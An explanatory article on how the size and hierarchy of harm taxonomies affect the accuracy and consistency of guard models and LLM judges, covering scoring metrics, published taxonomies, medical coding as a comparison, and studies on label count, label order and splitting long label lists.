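# How the size and hierarchy of a harm taxonomy affect automated classification

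## What a harm classifier is asked to decide

A harm classifier is a program that decides whether and how a text breaks a written policy. Companies that operate chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers to check what users type, what the model replies and what it does with any tools it has. Some harm classifiers are LLM judges, which are general language models that receive the policy and the text in a prompt and return a verdict. Others are guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe inputs, outputs or agent actions. Both kinds use a harm taxonomy, which is the set of categories the classifier may assign, along with their definitions and any grouping of them.

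Harm taxonomies differ greatly in length. A longer one allows finer verdicts but gives the classifier more chances to make mistakes. In a single answer, a classifier can correctly judge that a text is harmful, name the wrong kind of harm and miss some of the rules the text breaks. The choice of which verdict to score therefore greatly affects whether accuracy and consistency fall as the taxonomy grows, and whether it helps to arrange the categories in a tree or show the classifier only a shortlist.

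### One text, three answers

Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has a policy with 14 categories, for example. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its developer site, lists them there as S1 to S14 with their definitions. S1, Violent Crimes, covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse unlawful violence toward people or animals. S2, Non-Violent Crimes, covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as threats and intimidation, fraud, theft, arson, drug offences and hacking. S10, Hate, covers replies that demean or dehumanize people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, disability or religion.

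Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a letter to the family next door, and it does. The letter calls people of the family's religion vermin and warns that the family's car will burn unless they move away.

At its simplest, a classifier decides only whether this letter is safe or unsafe, and the answer is unsafe. Some classifiers allow a value in between. The guard model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) can also return "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy.

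A second kind of verdict names the category of harm. When text violates its policy, Llama Guard 4 outputs "unsafe" and then the code of the category violated. In NVIDIA's sample run, a question about making a bomb produces "unsafe" and "S9", the code for Indiscriminate Weapons. A classifier that may name only one category would have to choose between S2 for the letter's threat and S10 for its insult, and the policy gives no basis for that choice unless it ranks its categories.

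Asking for the full set of violated rules avoids that problem but makes the task harder. For the letter, the set is S2 and S10, and an answer that omits either is incomplete. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way for AI agents. It treats a policy as an ordered list of rules, each with its own identifier, and the guard model must list the identifier of every rule that the recorded interaction violates. If the set is empty, the model prints a reserved marker. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of conversations paired with policies, also requires the complete set, and its cases contain around six violated rules on average.

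All three verdicts depend on the policy. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent record whose verdict changes when the policy does, although the request, the tool call and the successful delivery stay the same. Small differences in a policy's wording also matter, since a failed tool call can violate a rule against attempting an operation but comply with a rule against completing it. The classifier also needs to be told whose conduct to judge. If the chatbot had refused to write the letter, the user's request would still be a violation, but the reply would not.

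### Flat lists and trees

Llama Guard 4's taxonomy is a flat list of 14 categories, with none grouped under another. A hierarchy is a tree of categories, in which a parent groups narrower ones and a leaf has none below it. The definition of S2 lists six types of crime (personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber). If Meta made each type a category under S2, S2 would become a parent with six leaves, and the other 13 categories would remain leaves at the top level.

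A classifier could use the enlarged taxonomy in two ways. In flat classification, it would choose among all 19 leaves in one step and ignore the grouping. In top-down classification, it would first choose among the 14 top-level categories and then, if it chose S2, among the six leaves below it. The letter would fall under both personal crimes, where the definition places threats, and Hate.

Because a text can correctly receive several labels, the task is multi-label classification. Multiple labels are more likely when category definitions overlap. In Llama Guard 4, S1 includes hate-motivated violent crimes, S2 includes hate-motivated non-violent crimes, and Hate is a separate category, so a text about a hate crime can fit at least two categories.

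### Scoring the answers

Ten invented texts show how the usual metrics work and how much they can differ. The reference column gives the correct labels under Llama Guard 4's categories, and the last column gives an imaginary judge's answers.

| Text | Reference | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The letter to the neighbours | S2, S10 | S2 |
| 2. A phishing email | S2 | S2 |
| 3. Tips for shoplifting | S2 | S2 |
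| 4. A money-laundering scheme | S2 | S2 |
| 5. A plan to kidnap someone for ransom | S1 | S2 |
| 6. A racist joke | S10 | S10 |
| 7. Encouragement to vandalize a school | S2 | none |
| 8. A post that demeans disabled people | S10 | none |
| 9. A news report on a fraud trial | none | S2 |
| 10. A soup recipe | none | none |

On the binary verdict, the judge flags seven of the ten texts, and six of those seven are unsafe, so its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 6/7, or 0.86. Eight texts are unsafe in total, so its recall (the share of unsafe texts that it flags) is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. Accuracy, the share of texts with the right binary verdict, is 7/10, or 0.70.

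Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are two common ways to compute a single F1 across several categories. Micro-F1 pools all the label decisions before computing the score. The judge assigns seven labels, the reference contains nine, and five match, so micro-precision is 5/7, micro-recall is 5/9 and micro-F1 is 0.63. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category. The judge's F1 is 0.73 on S2, 0.50 on S10 and zero on S1, whose only example it mislabelled, so macro-F1 is 0.41. Common labels dominate micro-F1, whereas macro-F1 gives a category with one example the same weight as a category with five.

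Authors use "macro" for averages over different things. Feng and colleagues use it for an average over two classes, compliant and violating. They do not average over rules, and could hardly do so, because the same identifier in their data refers to different rules in different policies.

Exact match, the strictest of these measures, is the share of texts for which the whole predicted set is correct. The judge gets texts 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 entirely right, so it scores 0.50. The letter counts as a failure even though the judge found the threat. An empty answer to a harmless text counts as a success, as it does for Feng and colleagues. The score therefore depends on the mix of texts. Half of their 1,000 test examples are compliant, so a guard model that always answered "no violation" would score 50% on exact match without identifying any violated rule.

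Text 5 deserves a closer look. The judge filed a kidnapping under non-violent crimes, which is a mistake about the category but not about whether the text is harmful. Suppose it had answered S1:

| Metric | With the S1/S2 confusion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

A single confusion between two harm categories nearly halves the macro-F1 but does not change the binary verdict. A longer taxonomy has more neighbouring categories to mix up, so it could lower category scores a great deal without letting through a larger number of harmful texts.

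This holds only for confusions between one harm and another. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that predicts the binary label and the harm categories separately. One rule it considers for combining them makes the verdict unsafe if either the binary label is unsafe or the model assigns any harm category. Under that rule, swapping S1 and S2 doesn't change the verdict, but wrongly assigning a category to the report of the fraud trial makes the verdict on a safe text unsafe. Confusing two harms can still change the verdict when an operator enforces only part of the taxonomy. If a company had switched off S2, the kidnapping plan would pass.

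Test sets can also separate the two abilities. The Qwen Team tested its model's choice of category only on unsafe texts. This test measures how well the model tells harms apart, but not how often it misses harm or flags safe text as harmful.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy, in the broad sense, is agreement with a reference label. Reliability is agreement among verdicts on the same text across repeat runs, different judges, and changes in the order of the categories. A judge that labels the letter only S2 on every run is perfectly repeatable but wrong each time. A judge whose answers vary between runs can't be right every time, because when two runs return different sets of categories for the same text, at most one can match the reference.

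Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability when most texts are harmless, since two judges who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two judges each flag ten of the same 100 texts as unsafe, but have only five flagged texts in common, they agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, an observed agreement of 0.90. Two judges who each flagged a tenth of the texts at random would agree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the observed agreement.

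Kappa also depends on whether it is calculated for the safe/unsafe verdict or for the category. If one judge labels the letter S2 and another labels it S10, they agree that it is unsafe but disagree about the category. Two judges can therefore have a high kappa on the binary question and a low one on the categories.

Reordering is a strict test because the order and numbering of the rules carry no meaning. If Meta moved Hate to the top of the list and renumbered it S1, the right answer for the letter would have a new code but refer to the same category. In their training data, Feng and colleagues shuffle the rules, change the identifiers and update the reference verdict to match, so that the model learns to follow a rule's meaning rather than its position.

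### Medical coding as a comparison

Few experiments have varied the size of a safety taxonomy directly, but hospitals have long sorted texts into a far larger set of categories. A clinical coder reads the documents from a patient's visit or stay and assigns standard codes used for reimbursement, planning and research. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a systematic review, lists diagnoses, symptoms, medical history, laboratory results and discharge summaries among these documents. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains; the United States uses its own version, ICD-10-CM, for diagnoses. ICD is a tree whose chapters follow body systems or types of condition and divide into blocks, then three-character categories, then subcategories and finally codes of up to seven characters. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM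 Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) require American coders to report only the final codes, never a parent. Coders must also look up a term in an alphabetical index, then verify the code in the full structured list. The tree keeps growing. In October 2026, according to the coding firm HIAcode, the code I42.0 for dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, became the parent of three new codes, one of them for the inherited form.

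*Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues, 2023) counts about 96,000 entries in the whole tree, of which 73,000 are codes that a coder can assign and 23,000 are parents. The official file used in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) has 74,719 assignable codes, and the 190 additions and 30 deletions of October 2026 bring the total to roughly 74,900. Most of them are rare in practice. Like harm classification, medical coding is multi-label (a solved example in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) has 17 codes for one discharge summary), has many categories that overlap in meaning, and uses written rules to settle the boundaries, including notes on which codes exclude each other. Researchers have worked on automating it since the late 1990s, so it offers evidence on long lists, trees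 and shortlists that safety research mostly lacks. However, it has no counterpart to the verdict "safe", because every visit has some reason and the guidelines require a code for it, even when the coder has only a symptom to go on. Results from medical coding are therefore relevant to the choice of category and to the full set of labels, but much less to whether a classifier notices harm.

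## How large safety taxonomies are and what their categories are for

Published harm taxonomies are far smaller than ICD, but the largest have hundreds of times as many categories as the smallest. The first Llama Guard had six, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a paper on a family of small guard models. Llama Guard 4 has 14, of which 13 are hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and one covers abuse of code interpreters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model whose taxonomy has 2,940 subcategories.

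Taxonomies between these extremes serve different purposes. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents one written at NVIDIA to label conversations for training guard models. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the content rules of the gaming platform Roblox. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) pools 13 existing datasets into one called GuardEval. Three other papers use categories only for testing. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots reply, using a benchmark called DiagSafe, while *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) test the guards themselves.

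| Taxonomy | Categories, from broadest to narrowest level | Main use of the narrowest level |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O | 11 | Balancing a test set |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Answers at run time |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core, plus 9 finer | Labelling data, answers at run time |
| RobloxGuard | 25 | Policy text, generating training data |
| DiagSafe | 11 / 34 / 84 | Generating test prompts and marking criteria |
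| GuardEval | 23 / 106 | Labelling training data |
| Poly-Guard | 400+ categories / 1,000+ rules | Generating test data |
| Opir | 16 / 126 / 854 | Generating training data |
| HaloGuard | 46 / 490 / 2,940 | Generating training data |

The totals overstate how many kinds of harm the larger taxonomies distinguish. Opir's 854 leaves include 24 for safe text and 12 for uncertain cases. HaloGuard's total includes 524 subcategories of ordinary harmless requests, about topics such as programming or daily life. Some of its remaining 2,416 subcategories describe harmless text that resembles a harmful request. GuardEval's 106 equals the sum of the category counts of its 13 sources, and 49 of those categories come from HateBase, a hate-speech collection. Poly-Guard has separate categories for each of eight domains, such as finance and education, so similar harms can appear more than once.

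The nine finer categories in Aegis 2.0 cover additional harms, such as malware and copyright violations, rather than subdividing the 12 core categories. Annotators who found no suitable category could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later standardized those descriptions into these nine categories.

### Three jobs for a category

A category can be a label that the classifier returns, a piece of policy text that it reads, or a target for generating training and test data. The same taxonomy can serve all three purposes, and the number of categories can differ for each.

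Operators need category labels at run time because a bare "unsafe" gives them little to act on. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the software around a guard model usually has to tell users why it blocked their request. A label can also determine how an application handles a prompt. In an example from *HaloGuard 1.0*, an application automatically blocks a prompt that the guard confidently labels as seeking help with a cyberattack, but sends a less certain case of regulated professional advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

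Categories used as policy text define what the classifier should look for. Ghosh and colleagues compared versions of their guard with and without the nine finer categories in its prompt. Including them raised the average F1 on the safe/unsafe verdict across four tests from 0.787 to 0.803, although the score fell on one test. They attribute the gain to harms in one of their test sources, WildGuard, that the core categories omit, such as phishing and malware. The longer list therefore probably helped by covering more harms, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of dividing the same harms more finely.

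Giving a judge a more detailed description of a category does not always improve its classifications. Each of DiagSafe's 84 labels has a specification that defines the harm and describes both forbidden and permitted behaviour. Li and colleagues tested several judges on 236 chatbot replies that people had already labelled. Hy3, the LLM judge that did best, agreed with the human labels on 87.3% of replies with only a generic safety prompt and on 86.9% with the specification for the relevant label, a difference of one reply.

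Agreement rose to 95.3% when Hy3 instead received criteria it had written in advance for each test prompt, based on the specification. Two other judges, which had not written the criteria, also did best with them, at 89.4% and 90.3%. The specifications were therefore more useful for writing narrower instructions than for the judge to read directly.

The third job, generating data, doesn't require the classifier to have the categories in its own taxonomy. Kang and colleagues extracted their rules from more than 150 policy documents. For each rule, they used language models to write examples that break it and safe examples on the same topic. They then tested 19 guards, most of which have much shorter taxonomies, and scored only their safe/unsafe verdicts, separately for each category. On the rules for Instagram, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation,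 a weakness that an overall score would have hidden.

In the same breakdown, average F1 across 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 and fell to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4.

Li and colleagues also use fine categories to compare chatbots. Three of the chatbots they tested had nearly the same overall rate of unsafe replies, between 18.6% and 20.9%. Their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0% on radiological and nuclear weapons, one of the 34 categories at DiagSafe's middle level.

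### How HaloGuard uses its subcategories

HaloGuard's developers wrote their taxonomy before they generated any training data. The taxonomy has 46 policies, 29 for harms and 17 for ordinary harmless requests. Each policy is divided into categories and then subcategories, and each subcategory serves as an instruction for generating prompts.

The entry for arson, for example, lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", and names the legitimate activities that a guard would most easily mistake for arson, such as fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless version that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the intent. Because the two prompts use similar words, the guard can't rely on keywords to tell them apart. The developers also vary the form of the prompts (a direct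 request, a role-play, a hypothetical question) and the amount of detail they ask for.

*HaloGuard 1.0* argues that this method needs narrow subcategories. A model asked for examples of a broad harm tends to produce a few typical ones, whereas separate instructions for each subcategory force it to cover less obvious forms. A harmless twin is also hard to define for a category as wide as violence, because almost any topic could be its neighbour, while the neighbours of arson are easy to name.

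The finished dataset has 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful. The guard model generates one or more of 75 labels rather than choosing among 2,940 answers. Each label combines a verdict with a policy area, and the developers reduce the result to "safe" or "unsafe" for benchmark tests.

The smaller version of HaloGuard (0.8 billion parameters) averages an F1 of 0.909 on that binary verdict across seven tests. This is the best result among the open guards compared, some of which are more than 30 times larger. It shows that a model can learn from thousands of subcategories without having to output their labels.

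Comparing HaloGuard with its competitors does not show how much the subcategories contributed, because HaloGuard also differs from them in its paired examples, its 46 languages and the size of its dataset. Its developers also used the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, WildGuard and ToxicChat as style models and difficult examples, and four of the seven tests come from those collections.

### Results at the category level

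Few developers of guards with fine taxonomies report how often their guards choose the right category. Stepanov and Smechov report this for their guard, Opir. It reads a text together with a list of candidate labels, scores each label separately and returns those above a threshold. The operator can supply a different list each time, so Opir can use categories outside its own tree. To train Opir, Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each category in the tree, then added harder variants, safe examples and parts of existing datasets.

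On 17 category tasks from public benchmarks, the large version of Opir has a mean accuracy of 0.543. It does best on XSTest (0.944), a test of whether guards overreact to safe prompts that look dangerous, and worst on the behaviour labels of JailbreakBench (0.258). The paper compares these results with only two outside models, both of similar design. It leaves out guards that generate their answers as text, on the grounds that they don't produce a full set of category scores. Going by the individual results in the paper, each of the two averages about 0.42. (The averages printed there are slightly lower, at 0.40 and 0.41.)

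The same version of Opir averages a macro-F1 of 0.805 on 12 binary tasks. The datasets and metrics differ, so the gap between this score and the category score of 0.543 only roughly indicates how much harder it is to identify the type of harm than to detect that harm is present. The category score also doesn't measure how well Opir would choose among its own 854 leaves, because the correct answers in the category tests come from the benchmarks' much shorter lists.

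In GuardEval, Machlovi and colleagues train a guard called GGuard on data with 106 fine categories. Their main result is a macro-F1 of 0.832, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Llama Guard. These scores measure the safe/unsafe verdict on prompts, not classification into the 106 categories. A more detailed table in the same paper lists a macro-F1 of 0.776 for GGuard on prompts and an F1 of 0.828 on the unsafe class alone.

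The authors left the 106 fine categories out of their test set because they considered scores at that level unreliable. In the examples they looked at from the 23 broader categories, when GGuard missed the reference category, it almost always chose a neighbouring one and still returned "unsafe". For instance, it often confused criminal planning with illegal activity, which is the same kind of error as filing a kidnapping under non-violent crimes.

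Machlovi and colleagues conclude that finer categories are necessary for a robust guard. Their experiments don't establish this, because they compare models before and after training on GuardEval. Any improvement could come from the more than 130,000 examples rather than from the 106 labels. A fair test would train two models on the same texts, one with fine labels and one with coarse ones.

Scoring rules can also make category results look better. Ghosh and colleagues report category accuracy of up to 94% for their guard, but they grouped categories into broader themes and counted any answer within the correct theme as right. If hate speech and harassment shared a theme, for example, confusing them would not count as an error.

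### The advantage of a familiar taxonomy

A guard usually does better on the taxonomy it was trained on than on an unfamiliar one of similar size. Its training examples show how that policy's rules apply, including rules that other policies lack. Roblox, for example, has categories for soliciting donations and for directing users to other platforms, which a general-purpose guard would be unlikely to flag. The test texts may also resemble the training texts in style, especially when both come from the same collection.

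Nandwana and colleagues measured how much training on a platform's own policy can affect a guard's score. Their guard, Roblox Guard 1.0, gives a binary verdict and was trained partly on about 174,000 synthetic examples based on Roblox's policy. It scores an F1 of 79.6% on Roblox's own test, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, a general model, and between 3.5% and 55.5% for five guards from other developers.

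F1 on the Roblox test fell to 20.3% when the guard was trained without the synthetic examples. Removing them also shrank the training set by 45%, which could have weakened the guard in general, but the loss was far smaller on most public tests. F1 fell from 91.9% to 89.4% on Aegis and from 87.3% to 85.3% on BeaverTails, another public safety dataset. Most of the guard's lead on the Roblox test therefore seems to come from familiarity with the policy, although F1 also dropped by 21 points on OpenAI's moderation test.

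A similar pattern appears in GuardEval, where the guard model WildGuard scores 0.889 on its developers' own test but 0.278 on the new one. Both tests ask only for a safe/unsafe verdict, so having more categories to choose from does not explain the lower score.

The same caution applies to Opir's category results. Two of its largest leads are on the category tasks from Aegis and WildGuard, and Stepanov and Smechov included parts of both datasets in its training data. Without those two tasks, Opir's average falls to 0.52, while the two outside models average about 0.44 and 0.43. This reduces Opir's lead from about 0.12 to about 0.08. Training data may also have helped one of the outside models, GLiGuard, which scores highest on all three tasks from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. Stepanov and Smechov suspect that GLiGuard was trained on similar prompts.

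### Why some designers use fewer categories

Waibl and colleagues wanted categories that covered the main harms evenly and were few enough to manage. They rejected some existing taxonomies for having more than 50 categories and others for leaving out important harms. Some were uneven, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. They settled on 11 categories. Three, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, correspond to systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

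They had to keep the number of categories manageable because their test set has 100 harmful prompts for each one. With 300 harmless prompts added, the set contains 1,400 prompts, and two authors approved every one. The same quota for DiagSafe's 84 labels would require 8,400 harmful prompts. Even with 11 categories, they could not find enough existing examples for two of them, harm to minors and "Integrity & Quality", and had to generate more.

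Rare harms cause the same problem in larger taxonomies. Of the 2,872 examples in Roblox's test set, 124 concern illegal and regulated goods but only one concerns intellectual property, so the guard's result on intellectual property depends on a single answer. Ghosh and colleagues say they need more data on threats and on sexual content involving minors, both core categories in Aegis 2.0.

Designers can merge rare categories until each has enough examples, or they can generate the missing text. Merging makes the label less informative, while generated examples may not resemble what users write. HaloGuard's developers set a target number of prompts to generate for each subcategory and repeated examples from those that still had too few. They acknowledge that finer divisions can lead to inconsistent boundaries and incorrect labels. To limit the harm from incorrect labels, they rely on a binary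 verdict and have a language model check the data.

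## What happens to accuracy as the list of labels grows

When a model must pick exactly one label from a list of n, a random guess has a 1 in n chance of being right, so accuracy from guessing falls as the list grows. Models also lose accuracy for at least four other reasons, which require different remedies.

A new label may be close in meaning to an existing one. A plan to kidnap someone for ransom is easy to place when the choice is between Violent Crimes and Hate, but harder once the list also has Extortion and Unlawful Detention. A longer list also makes the prompt longer, and the model must find the relevant definition among many irrelevant ones. The order of the labels can affect the model's answer. With a list of any length, the rule annotators used to apply a label may not be clear from its name.

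Splitting one category into six adds neighbouring labels, lengthens both the text and the list of options, and may introduce unstated rules. Because these changes happen together, a drop in accuracy isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

### Two theories of how error grows

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari treat the inputs to a trained classifier as points in a space, where similar inputs lie close together and each class occupies its own region. They derive a power law for the probability of error:

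error ∝ n^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here n is the number of classes, D is the total number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. The exponent 2/d combines two effects, each contributing a factor of n^(1/d). With D fixed, each class has only D/n examples, so a new input tends to lie further from the nearest example of its own class. The regions occupied by the classes are also packed more tightly, so the classifier's output must change more steeply from one region to the next.

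The derivation assumes that every input has one right answer, that all classes have the same number of examples, that each class forms a single connected region and that the classifier has learned its training examples perfectly. It also assumes that the classifier is no steeper than necessary. Harm classification fits these assumptions poorly because a text can break several rules at once and some harms are rare. An LLM judge that works from written definitions may have no labelled examples of a category, in which case D has no obvious meaning.

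Nadgir and colleagues tested the law on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They merged or split its 20 broader groups to make tasks with different numbers of equal-sized classes, then trained an image model on each. The error for n classes followed the curve 0.036 × n^0.31 + 0.02, which gives about 9% for 10 classes and 17% for 100. The exponent implies a d of 6.45, which they consider close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5. The error also followed the predicted curves in a second test, on artificial data whose dimension they could set.

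If error grows with n, several small choices may be more accurate than one large one. In the theory, when a task is split into steps, n^(2/d) becomes the sum of nᵢ^(2/d), where nᵢ is the number of options at step i. For a fixed number of final answers, this sum is lowest when every step has the same number of options, ideally e^(d/2). With d = 6.45, that is about 25 options per step. The calculation below uses this d to compare one step with two (lower is better).

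| Final labels | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.27 | 3.07 (2 options, then 7) |
| 100 | 4.17 | 4.08 (10, then 10) |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 5.84 (about 32, then 32) |

On these figures, splitting the choice into steps would lower accuracy for a policy the size of Llama Guard 4's, barely change it at 100 labels and raise it at 1,000. The value of d comes from photographs, so the break-even point for harm policies could be quite different. The theory also assumes that the classifier learns each step from as much data as it would have for the single choice.

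Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer Inference for Large-Scale Visual Recognition with Multimodal Large Language Models*, start instead from a model that reads the whole list of labels in its prompt. They derive a lower bound on its error:

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2β) / log n

I is the most information about the right label that the model can extract. β measures how unevenly the cases are spread across the n labels. No label accounts for more than β/n of the cases, so β is 1 when all labels are equally common. The bound rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Identifying one of n equally likely labels takes log₂ n bits of information, and a model that extracts less must sometimes be wrong. If I is 5 bits and β is 1, the error rate is at least about 10% with 100 labels and about 40% with 1,000.

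The weak point is the claim that I has a fixed ceiling. Ye and colleagues base this claim on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its prompt. Attention spreads over more labels as the list grows, so each label receives 1/n of it on average. But a model could give the right label far more than average, and Ye and colleagues rule this out only by assuming that no label dominates. The bound is also uninformative when one label is very common. If half of all texts are safe and "safe" is one of the labels, β is at least n/2, and the formula gives a minimum error of zero or less however long the list is.

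Accuracy fell steeply in experiments where models labeled photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using lists of 10 to 1,000 candidate labels. Llama 3.2-11B-Vision was right 88.6% of the time with 20 labels but only 0.5% with 1,000. Qwen3-VL-8B was still right 67.6% of the time with 1,000. Because the two models differed so much on the same list, the number of labels can't by itself determine the error rate.

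### One general model on 46 test sets

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, compared short and long label lists across many kinds of text. They tested Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" from TypeSafe that takes a text and a set of named options and returns a probability for each option. They replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev and scored it on 46 test sets using the papers' own metrics. Jev received instructions and definitions from the papers but no training examples.

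Jev's score as a fraction of the original method's fell from a median of 0.87 on test sets with at most ten labels to 0.61 on those with a hundred or more. This fraction was negatively correlated with the number of labels (rho = −0.48). Jev matched or beat the original method on five of the six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300.

The correlation has many exceptions. When sorting scientific abstracts into 53 fields, Jev had an accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 70.2% for the original method. On a hate-speech task with only six labels, Jev's macro-F1 was 41.9, compared with 60.0 for the original method. The share also isn't a direct measure of Jev's accuracy. On 38 of the test sets, the original method was trained on labelled data, so the share could fall because training helps more when there are many labels to learn.

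The group with a hundred or more answers is also small. It appears to contain eight test sets, three of them from one paper on cyberattack techniques. Jev scored zero on two of the eight, at least partly because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals and the metric requires very small probabilities. The median is 0.61 with or without those two.

Šuppa and Kopčan then assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. For 18, the cause was an annotation convention that isn't clear from the label's name. A large label space was the main cause for only 4. They attributed one to coarse probabilities and classed the remaining 11 as other or unclear.

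The rules for assigning causes partly explain the low count for large label spaces. A test set could be assigned that cause only if it had at least 100 options or used codes whose names don't convey their meaning, which ruled out most of the 34 test sets. Even so, conventions were the main cause assigned to two of the five test sets with more than 300 possible answers. The counts are approximate, since a language model drafted the causes and the author who checked them changed 7 of the 34.

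### Rules that the names leave out

In the six-way hate-speech task, the annotators followed an unstated convention of also applying the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference. Shortening the list would fix this only if it also removed or redefined that label.

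If missing rules cause such errors, stating them should help. Šuppa and Kopčan started with questions that an automated search had improved using labelled examples. They took 65 sentences that state a convention from the improved questions and added them to the original ones, which raised the score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The full improved questions gained 14.4 points, and deleting the same sentences from them lowered the score by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Stating the rules therefore accounted for a small part of the improvement. Training on examples helped more. On 13 tasks, fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 labelled examples closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the original methods.

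A written rule also helps only if the model uses it. According to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), deleting every definition left accuracy unchanged for three versions of a model called LAYA and for an ordinary language model. Yet the definitions were enough on their own when the options were called A and B. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tests whether models follow names or definitions by swapping which definition goes with which name. A model that follows definitions should then return the other name, but models sometimes kept the same name and so chose the opposite meaning.

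Such models are not always sensitive to option names. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, another system, VON, returned the same probabilities whatever the options were called. For a model that was sensitive to names, changing only how the options were written into the input could remove the effect. Where names do affect the answer, better names can help a great deal, though not reliably. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Reddit replies to misinformation, labels worded for the topic raised one model's F1 from 0.31 to 0.54 on environmental posts, using the same reference annotations. The gain was 0.03 on health and almost zero on immigration.

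### The order of the labels

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to grade film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They then reversed the numbering, so that 5 meant very negative, and changed the worked examples in the prompt to match. The models changed their verdicts on 8.5% to 19.5% of the 200 reviews. GPT-5.4 was the most stable.

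In this test the models always chose their most likely output, which largely rules out random variation. When Wang and colleagues allowed some randomness, as many applications do, in six of the ten models reversing the labels caused significantly more changes than repeating the same prompt.

For Qwen3-8B, going from five classes to three raised accuracy by 25 points and reduced the changes caused by label order by 16 points. With two classes, the improvements were 44 and 17 points. Of the eight prompt and model factors tested, only reducing the number of classes consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

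Some of the gain in accuracy from a shorter scale is due to chance, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with five classes, 33% with three and 50% with two. Shortening the scale to three classes also removes similar labels, so the model no longer has to separate "negative" from "very negative". The size of the label-order effect may not carry over to harm policies, whose categories don't form a scale. An operator can check for it simply by shuffling the categories and running the same texts again. Fixing it may be harder, since neither of the two published calibration methods tested reduced it.

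### One long prompt or many short ones

To isolate the effect of a long prompt, Ye and colleagues split the same list of labels into groups of ten. The model picked one label or "None" from each group, and they repeated the process with the chosen labels until one remained.

With 1,000 labels, splitting the list into groups of ten raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 67.6% to 71.2%. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since voting among several answers to the full list gave 67.3%. Splitting removed only about 4 of the model's 32 points of error, although it may also have introduced some new errors. Groups of two reached only 69.3% because they required more rounds and gave the model fewer labels to compare in each one.

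Splitting a list of about 21,000 labels into groups of 100 had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy from 45.5% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.2% to 37.9% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The smaller model's near-zero score was mostly due to how it received the labels, rather than a failure to recognize the images.

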